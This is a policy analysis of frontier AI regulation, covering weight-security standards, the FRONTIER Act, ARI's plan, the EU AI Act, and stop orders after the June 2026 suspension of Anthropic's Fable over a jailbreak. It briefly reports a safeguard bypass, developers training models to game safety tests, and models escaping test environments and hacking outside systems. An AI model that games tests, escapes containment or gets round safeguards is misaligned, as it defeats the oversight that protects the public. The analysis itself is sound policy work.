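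Schuett and colleagues put requirements for securing model weights near the middle of the range between general principles and specific rules. Good security depends on details that differ between companies, and experts are unsure how well some attacks on AI systems work. But national security agencies know a great deal about sophisticated thieves, and experts had already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance. Schuett and colleagues thought reporting duties could be more specific, since officials know roughly what information they need, but they wanted requirements for testing dangerous capabilities to stay general because no best practices existed in 2024.

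A law can set a general requirement and leave the details to a regulator and a standards body. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only requires a developer to explain how its cybersecurity protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The Under Secretary could add a regulation naming the kinds of attackers a developer must be able to stop. A standards body could then publish the 20-gigabyte limit as one accepted way of stopping them. If compression improved, only the published standard would need to change.

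Overall, the paper recommends starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and adding more rules as officials gain expertise. This assumes that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design them. That seems right for weight security, since testers can try to steal a decoy file without knowing the best way to protect it. The paper also assumes that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty because they are few and rich. This is less convincing, because a rich company can survive an unexpected ruling but may still invest less if officials can use a vague principle to extract concessions after a training run.

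Detailed rules protect developers from officials who change their minds, but they are easier to game. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during the test. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on a published safety test without making it safer in use.

American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and shifted toward principles from the 1990s, the reverse of what the paper recommends for AI. The shift came after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators lack that advantage, which is a good reason for them to start with principles.

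### Which risks the standards may cover

A statute can also limit the subjects that standards cover. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk and does not let the Under Secretary change the definition. The Under Secretary could add a new topic to the framework rules, such as staff training, but could not use the law to address election propaganda. This protects developers from a regulator that wants to use a safety law to regulate political opinions, but the public bears the risk that models will become dangerous in a way the definition leaves out.

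Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would make it easier to add a risk than to remove one. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, lists five risk domains that every safety framework must cover:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence operations
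- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

The regulator could add domains as new threats emerged, but only Congress could remove one of these five. For example, an administration that considered loss of control unrealistic could not remove it from the list.

The plan offers developers less protection. ARI says that statutory criteria would limit the regulator's discretion in setting standards, but the blueprint sets no threshold for how serious a new threat must be. Congress could fill this gap by requiring any new domain to involve harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act uses to define catastrophic risk. The regulator could then respond to a new kind of catastrophic risk without gaining power over every harm that AI might cause. Manipulation would still be difficult to regulate, because officials who judge whether a model manipulates people may end up judging its political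 content.

### A floor that can only rise

Under ARI's plan, the regulator would revise its minimum standards on a fixed cycle, and no revision could lower the safety margin set in the previous cycle. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* justifies this rule by arguing that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, with no outside standard to stop it. The rule would also restrain a regulator that industry or a new president had persuaded to be lenient.

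The regulator could still relax a technical measure if advances in safety made it unnecessary. Under the limit of 20 gigabytes a day, if the developer's monitoring catches any intruder within 10 days, a thief can take at most 200 of the 2,000 gigabytes, or 10% of the weights. If better monitoring catches intruders within two days, the regulator could raise the limit fivefold, to 100 gigabytes a day, and keep the same margin, because a thief could still take at most 200 gigabytes.

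That conclusion depends on how the regulator measures the margin. If it instead counted the days between catching the thief and the moment the theft would have been complete, the margin would shrink from 90 days under the old limit to 18 under the new one. The rising floor would then forbid a change that it allows under the other measure. ARI does not define a safety margin, so a statute based on its plan should either define one or expressly let the regulator choose the measure. Otherwise, after *Loper Bright*, judges would make that choice.

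Whether the regulator could correct a mistaken standard depends on the mistake. Suppose it also required two employees to approve every copy of the weights, and staff avoided the delay by sharing passwords. The requirement would then make theft easier, so dropping it would not lower the margin, and the regulator could do so at the next review. It could also drop a requirement that achieved nothing.

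Suppose researchers find that a thief with less than half of the weights cannot run the model at all. Letting the share a thief could take rise from 10% to 40% would then be harmless. It would violate the rising floor if the law measured the margin by that share, but not if the law measured the chance of a thief getting a working model. A measure closer to the harm itself lets the regulator fix more mistakes, but measures of harm are the hardest to construct.

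The rising floor works worst when a standard reduces risk by too little to justify its cost. For example, the regulator might have required expensive safeguards because it overestimated how much models help someone make a weapon. Any relaxation would slightly lower the safety margin, so only Congress could allow it. Under the nuclear backfit rule, regulators normally weigh the cost of a requirement before it takes effect, but ARI's blueprint includes no such test.

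Officials who cannot reverse a decision may also be slower to make it. Suppose a stricter standard would be worth 10 a year if it were right and would cost 15 a year if it were mistaken. The law lasts nine years, and officials discover after one year whether they were right. If p is the probability that the standard is right, its expected value is:

- 90p − 15(1 − p) if officials can withdraw a mistake after a year
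- 90p − 135(1 − p) if they have to keep it for all nine years

The first expression is positive when p is above about 14%, and the second only when p is above 60%. With these invented figures, a regulator that could change its mind would try many standards that a regulator that could not would reject. A rule meant to keep standards rising could therefore prevent some good ones from being adopted. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the regulator label a new standard as provisional for its first cycle, so that the floor rose only after the standard had been shown to work.

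ARI wants developers to be able to prompt stricter requirements in later cycles by demonstrating stronger safety measures. This could also lead developers to hide good safeguards, much as Soviet factory managers learned to hide spare capacity because planners raised their targets after a good year. A developer might still reveal a safeguard if it expected the new requirement to burden its rivals more.

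ARI would also let the regulator set standards higher than anything developers have yet shown to be feasible. The plan therefore sets a minimum but no legal limit on how demanding the next cycle's standards could be for developers. This makes sense if weak standards do far more harm than strict ones.

### Which developers the standards cover

A regulator can change a developer's duties without revising the standards, by changing which developers must meet them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for training compute, revenue and spending but cannot lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion.

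This limit fits badly with the bill's own instructions. The thresholds are supposed to separate developers whose activities present catastrophic risk from other developers, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But greater efficiency means an equally capable model takes less compute to train, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 is above the threshold of 10²⁶. An equally capable model would take 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027, and a new developer that trained only that model would have no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model was.

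The limit protects smaller developers from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. The largest developers will probably stay above the threshold even if it rises, because they keep using more compute. But if the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁷ and then found that models below it were dangerous, the bill would provide no way to lower it again. A careful official might therefore choose not to raise it, and small companies that posed little risk would continue to face duties meant for frontier developers.

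ARI starts with the same compute threshold, combined with spending of at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its regulator would have to review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute became a worse guide to capability, eventually replacing it with a definition based on what models can do. That definition would track danger more closely, but developers would find it harder to tell before training whether the law would cover a model, because they can calculate its compute in advance but may not know its capabilities until they have trained it.

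A more cautious approach leaves the decision with legislators. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. congressional bill that did not pass, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress recommended changes to the definition of a frontier model at least every two years. California's review works similarly. Developers can ignore such recommendations unless legislators act on them.

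It would be better to let the regulator raise or lower the threshold but require more notice to companies for a decrease. The FRONTIER Act delays any increase by at least 180 days, although an increase only relieves companies of duties. Companies newly covered by a lower threshold would need that delay much more.

### Review dates and sunsets

Fixed review dates can protect a developer even if it doesn't know what the next standard will contain. If standards could change only on 1 January, a developer that trained a model from February to June would face the same standards throughout. But if a new danger appeared in March, officials would have to wait nine months or use an emergency power, which ARI's plan includes for this reason. ARI doesn't specify how long the review cycle should be. The FRONTIER Act's yearly reviews give developers much less protection, because the Under Secretary can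 also change the framework rules between reviews.

A sunset goes further, ending a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years. Before then, reviewers would examine at staggered dates how well its functions were working, and the GAO, which audits for Congress, would report on each one. The draft Great American AI Act had a narrower sunset, which would have ended only its displacement of state laws after three years.

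A sunset ends a bad regime by a set date without developers having to persuade Congress to repeal it. Nine years is a long time to wait, though, when developers replace their models within a year or so. The public also risks losing a good regime because Congress is busy or deadlocked. In July 2023, the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed days after the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Under ARI's plan, stricter state laws would survive the sunset, but states might have little expertise in supervising developers if they had relied on the federal regulator for nine years.

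### How the EU AI Act changes

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 1 August 2024, combines several of these devices. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act states the main duties for the most capable models as principles. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks are large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

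The European Commission, the EU's executive, can revise some parts of this regime without new legislation, but not others:

| What changes | Who decides | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and criteria for systemic risk | Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| List of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Commission, by delegated act | The same, and removing a use must not reduce overall protection |
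| Classification of one model as posing systemic risk | Commission, by decision | The provider can contest it |
| Detailed methods of compliance | Drafters of codes and standards | Providers can show compliance in other ways |
| Banned practices and the main safety duties | Parliament and the Council | A new law |

A delegated act lets the Commission supplement or amend less essential parts of an EU law. The Commission can use one to change which models face the safety duties, but not to add a new duty. Developers therefore know the general duties in advance but are less certain about what will satisfy them.

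The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations may pose systemic risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can move the threshold in either direction. The instruction is ambiguous, however. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would keep the law focused on the leading models. But models trained with 10²⁵ operations would be no safer than before, and better training methods might make new ones more dangerous.

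The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model has unusual features that make it safe. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the duties apply, according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

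Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three under Article 97. If the Commission notified them of a lower threshold in February, it would normally take effect in May at the earliest, or in August if either asked for more time. This gives developers about as much notice as a training run takes. The check is limited because an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a large majority of governments, and the subject is technical enough that most politicians will pay little attention.

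The Commission's powers last for renewable five-year periods, and Parliament or the Council can revoke them at any time, according to the European Commission's *Article 97*. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a period ends. If neither objects by about May 2029, the Commission keeps its powers for another five years. Under ARI's sunset, by contrast, the regime would end unless Congress acted.

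Congress could not copy the EU's objection procedure, because under *INS v. Chadha* it needs a new law to cancel an executive decision. Congress can repeal a new federal rule quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but the president has to sign the repeal or both chambers have to override a veto. After a repeal, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorises it. If Congress repealed an AI testing rule because it was too burdensome, the agency might be unable to introduce a slightly lighter one, even after a serious accident.

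The Commission also shapes the law through guidance, which Parliament and the Council cannot block in this way. Its 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Guidelines don't bind courts, but a company that disregards them risks a dispute with the Commission, which can fine it.

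### Codes, standards and a late amendment

The EU relies on voluntary documents for most of the detail. Providers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. On security, for example, the code asks them to specify which attackers they intend to stop and lists measures for doing so. The code therefore falls between the principle and the rule in the example about weights.

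Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Signatories accept more detailed commitments in return for more certainty. The drafters can update a code faster than legislators can amend a law. However, companies have an interest in keeping the code's commitments light, and a company that dislikes a revision may decline to sign it.

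The EU plans to rely on harmonised standards as well. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the law. But standards bodies work slowly, partly because they seek consensus among many participants. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards for those systems were late.

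Without a delay, companies would have had to meet legal duties before they had the technical documents explaining how. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and legislators fast-tracked it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators acknowledged that late standards and delays in setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

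The EU designed the AI Act so that technical bodies could supply the detail without new legislation, but they did not supply it in time, so the EU needed new legislation anyway. An American law could have the same problem if the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for framework rules. A safer design would have each duty take effect a fixed period after its standard was published. This would protect developers from duties that nobody had explained, but it would also give opponents of a duty a reason to delay its standard. A fallback date, after which the duty would apply as a principle even without a standard, would reduce that incentive.

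The 2026 amendment also shows what the EU reserves for legislators. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission could not have added this ban by delegated act. When it opened an investigation of X in January over such images made with the Grok chatbot, it had to use a different law.

The legislators did give the Commission one new power in the same amendment. It can limit AI Act requirements that overlap with EU law on a product if that law already provides equivalent protection and the change does not reduce the level of protection. This resembles ARI's distinction between relaxing a measure and lowering a safety margin, except that officials can compare the AI Act with another set of legal requirements. That should make the condition easier for a court to apply than a general ban on lowering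 safety margins.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

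Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness. Many of those models will be obsolete by then, and a developer that began training a new one in February 2026 would not get this extra time.

The Commission also had to settle how it would use its powers, and an implementing regulation on this came into force on 10 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how providers must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can see the file and respond in writing to the preliminary findings. These rules make it harder for officials to penalise a developer without explaining why, but they don't define adequate safeguards.

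The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

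The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests still have legal force. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a provider of a general-purpose model to supply what the Commission asks for, and the Commission can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have gone beyond requests, so developers don't yet know how strictly it will interpret a word like "adequate".

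Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. But the Commission has a reason to hesitate, because President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. If officials held back for fear of American retaliation, developers would learn to expect weak enforcement, even though their duties under the AI Act would stay the same. Parliament could block a delegated act it considered too lenient, but it has no similar power to make the Commission open a case.

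## Orders to stop a model

Revising a standard takes months, so a government that discovers a danger in a model already in use may want to order the developer to withdraw it. The United States had no law written for that purpose in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models and the company took both offline for nearly three weeks. Congress now has several proposals for a proper procedure, and the June events are a useful test of them.

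### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable, which blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions and was available only to a few trusted partners, for defending computer systems. British and American officials had reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA.

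Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it. Senior officials then asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and Dario Amodei refused, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

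At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

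The letter did not explain the danger. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, gave the government's side in public. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the export order was a last resort.

Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, and only verbally, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process.

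Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. If these results are right, cutting off Fable took very little capability away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the public has not seen the government's evidence.

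On 26 June the government let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

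Anthropic had to negotiate this outcome because the original letter gave no condition for ending the order. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. When the restrictions began to ease, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was still unclear exactly how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

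### An export law used as a stop order

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets officials inform a company that it needs a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has regularly used private "is informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

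These provisions probably do not cover a model running on Anthropic's own computers. A foreign user exchanges text with the model but never receives the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner.

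Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That theory supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on foreigners using the model for any purpose. After the Supreme Court's tariff decision in *Learning Resources*, judges might also have doubted that Congress meant an export law to give officials the power to switch off AI models.

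The controls ended before any court could decide the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order Legion was challenging a week later. Such cases are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they reasoned badly.

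On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing explanation. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence supported the order, whether Commerce had judged every developer's models by the same standard, who could restore access, and on what criteria. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced separate bills on emergency powers in July.

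Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also said that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The administration has a good argument that it had to act quickly. If officials believed a jailbreak had exposed a serious cyber capability, they could not wait months for a new rule, so they used the power they had. But urgency does not explain why they told so little to the company that had to fix the problem. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year. A court later struck down that designation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence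 Briefing* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. These facts don't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but published reasons would have made that suspicion easier to test.

### Voluntary review with export controls behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order creating a voluntary review of new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber abilities. A developer therefore may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, though it can ask.

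The executive order disclaims any intention to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but that disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up the review. It did not stop Commerce from requiring a licence under export law.

The government's influence over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less formal. OpenAI had planned to give everyone access on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials, and the administration approved a wider launch in early July. Sam Altman publicly called the delay "bad news". Officials issued no order, so OpenAI had no decision to challenge in court. It had also just seen Anthropic refuse a similar request and lose two models. According to Lau and colleagues, Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for getting approval kept changing and were "always a secret,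 even to the administration itself".

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing because officials now decide what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It gave the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving one political party a new model before an election and denying it to the other. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

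Participation is still officially voluntary, but Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's procedure. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) likewise describes the framework as backed by the threat of export controls. A developer facing that threat has most of the burdens of a licence but no published tests, deadline for a decision or right of appeal.

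### Three designs for an emergency power

A law on stop orders has to specify what danger justifies an order, who issues it, who must prove what, how long it lasts and who reviews it. It also has to specify whether officials can avoid this procedure by using another law.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to stop a model. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, while a final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order is issued, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary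 must lift it once the developer meets them. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, known as AEGIS, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model but could not suspend it alone. The judge could also halt a developer's internal use of a model. If an independent evaluator's assessment found an imminent risk, the evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing it. Politico published the draft in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the procedure.

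Under ARI's plan, senior officials in offices named by the statute could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, recall the model, or order a specific fix. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the judge considered the request, but would lapse if the judge did not rule within a fixed period.

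| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | AEGIS draft | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar scale | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Named officials, then a judge |
| Burden of proof | No evidence in the letter | On the Secretary, at a hearing after the order | On Commerce, before any order | On the government, which needs substantial evidence |
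| Duration | Until further notice | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Apparently for the judge to decide | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court |
| Review | Lawsuit over legal authority | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington | A judge makes the original decision | Expedited ruling, then normal appeals |
| Other federal powers | Unrestricted | Barred if used on the same grounds | Other agencies barred; export controls remain | No restriction proposed |

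The burden of proof matters most when the facts are unclear. The FRONTIER Act places it on the Secretary, but the model may already be offline by the time of the hearing, so in an emergency the burden affects only how long the model stays off the market. Under AEGIS, the model stays in use if the case is unclear. ARI's test of substantial evidence is fairly easy for the government to meet. In American law, the phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if the judge would have reached a different one. If competent experts were evenly divided about a jailbreak, the government could win.

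The time limits also protect developers to very different degrees. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. By then the developer's rivals might well have released something better. A 72-hour order under ARI's plan would do much less commercial damage, but the plan doesn't ban a second order on the same facts. Congress could prevent this by requiring new evidence for any repeat order.

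The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity could conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes an emergency power for the Department of Homeland Security, which would only have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. If Congress passed both bills as written, Homeland Security would have a power to stop models that the FRONTIER Act reserves for Commerce.

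### The June facts under each design

Lutnick would have found the FRONTIER Act's trigger hard to meet if Anthropic was right about the evidence. For weapons, the bill counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available", so a jailbreak that let Fable do what older models already did for anyone would not qualify. If Sacks was right that the jailbreak helped to make a cyber weapon work, it might qualify, provided the weapon could plausibly do harm on the scale the bill requires.

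Lutnick would not have had to prove any of this on 12 June, since a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order. Officials might also have argued that asking Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable had already given it notice and a chance to cure. But the order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, so Anthropic could have started work on the right problem that evening. The 45-day limit would have made no difference, because the order would not have expired until 27 July, nearly four weeks after the real controls ended.

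Under AEGIS, Fable would have stayed online at least until Commerce found a judge, which could have been quick because emergency judges can act at weekends. On the evidence now public, a judge would probably have refused the order. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said that an independent evaluator's assessment should support such a request, and Amazon, which produced the report, is an investor in Anthropic. Commerce might have needed an evaluator who agreed with Amazon to make a convincing application.

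Under ARI's plan, Fable would have gone offline immediately, as it did in June. The government would then have had until 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June to ask a court for more time. It would probably have met that deadline, because filing a request is much easier than getting it granted. The suspension might have lasted a week or two while the judge decided, but the government would have had to show its evidence to someone outside the administration within three days.

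None of the three proposals clearly rules out a repeat of what Commerce did. The FRONTIER Act is the exclusive route only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Cimino has said that AEGIS would not replace export controls, and ARI proposes no limit on other powers. An official who wanted to avoid giving reasons could keep using export law instead of the new procedure.

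Congress could close this gap by requiring the same disclosure and court review for any order that restricts a model, whatever law it relies on, as the Center for American Progress recommends. Such a clause would need an exception for traditional export controls, such as limits on sending a model's weights abroad. It would still not cover the GPT-5.6 case, where OpenAI agreed to a government request. A duty to publish such requests after a few weeks might help, because officials would know that their requests would become public.

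The public record does not show how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, Commerce's AI centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler pointed to the same centre when asked who had assessed the risks for the government. These accounts are hard to reconcile without CAISI's findings or any other evidence officials relied on. It is also unclear whether the government lifted the controls because the new classifier worked, because Anthropic promised to cooperate, or because the suspension had become embarrassing.

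### The threshold in Anthropic's draft

Most of the dispute over AEGIS has been about when a judge could act. A judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

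Critics say this is too late. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the industry's recent safety failures came near those figures, although models escaped test environments and probed outside networks. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, makes the same point about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft.

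Cimino answered that the figures came directly from California law. Cimino thinks the power to halt a model is substantial, so a court should apply a meaningful standard before anyone uses it. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same figures, so the threshold alone doesn't make AEGIS the weaker bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI did call AEGIS weaker, citing its lack of rulemaking and its emergency power. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a reason Bullock offered for both, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those provisions.

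The critics' examples are weaker than they seem. The threshold applies to harm that a model might do next, so a judge can act before anyone dies. An attack that did little damage could be good evidence that the same model might soon do much more. According to Cimino, the draft would also require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack.

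AEGIS borrows its figures from state law but uses them for a different purpose. In California, they determine which risks a developer must plan for, so a high figure reduces the developer's paperwork. AEGIS uses them to decide when the government may intervene, and the draft adds that the risk must be imminent. A model that was slowly getting better at escaping control might not pose an imminent risk until it was too late to stop it.

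The threshold is clear about the size of the harm but gives no probability, so its defenders are only half right to call it clear. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model will enable a $20 billion cyberattack within a month. The damage would be 20 times the threshold, but one judge might call a 2% chance an imminent risk and another might not. A developer reading the statute could not predict how its judge would rule.

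A single threshold also has to cover every kind of order. Congress could set a lower threshold for narrow restrictions, such as requiring a developer to block a particular technique, and keep the high one for taking a whole model offline. ARI's plan already lets officials order specific fixes. Such an order might have been enough in June, since Anthropic eventually supplied a better classifier.

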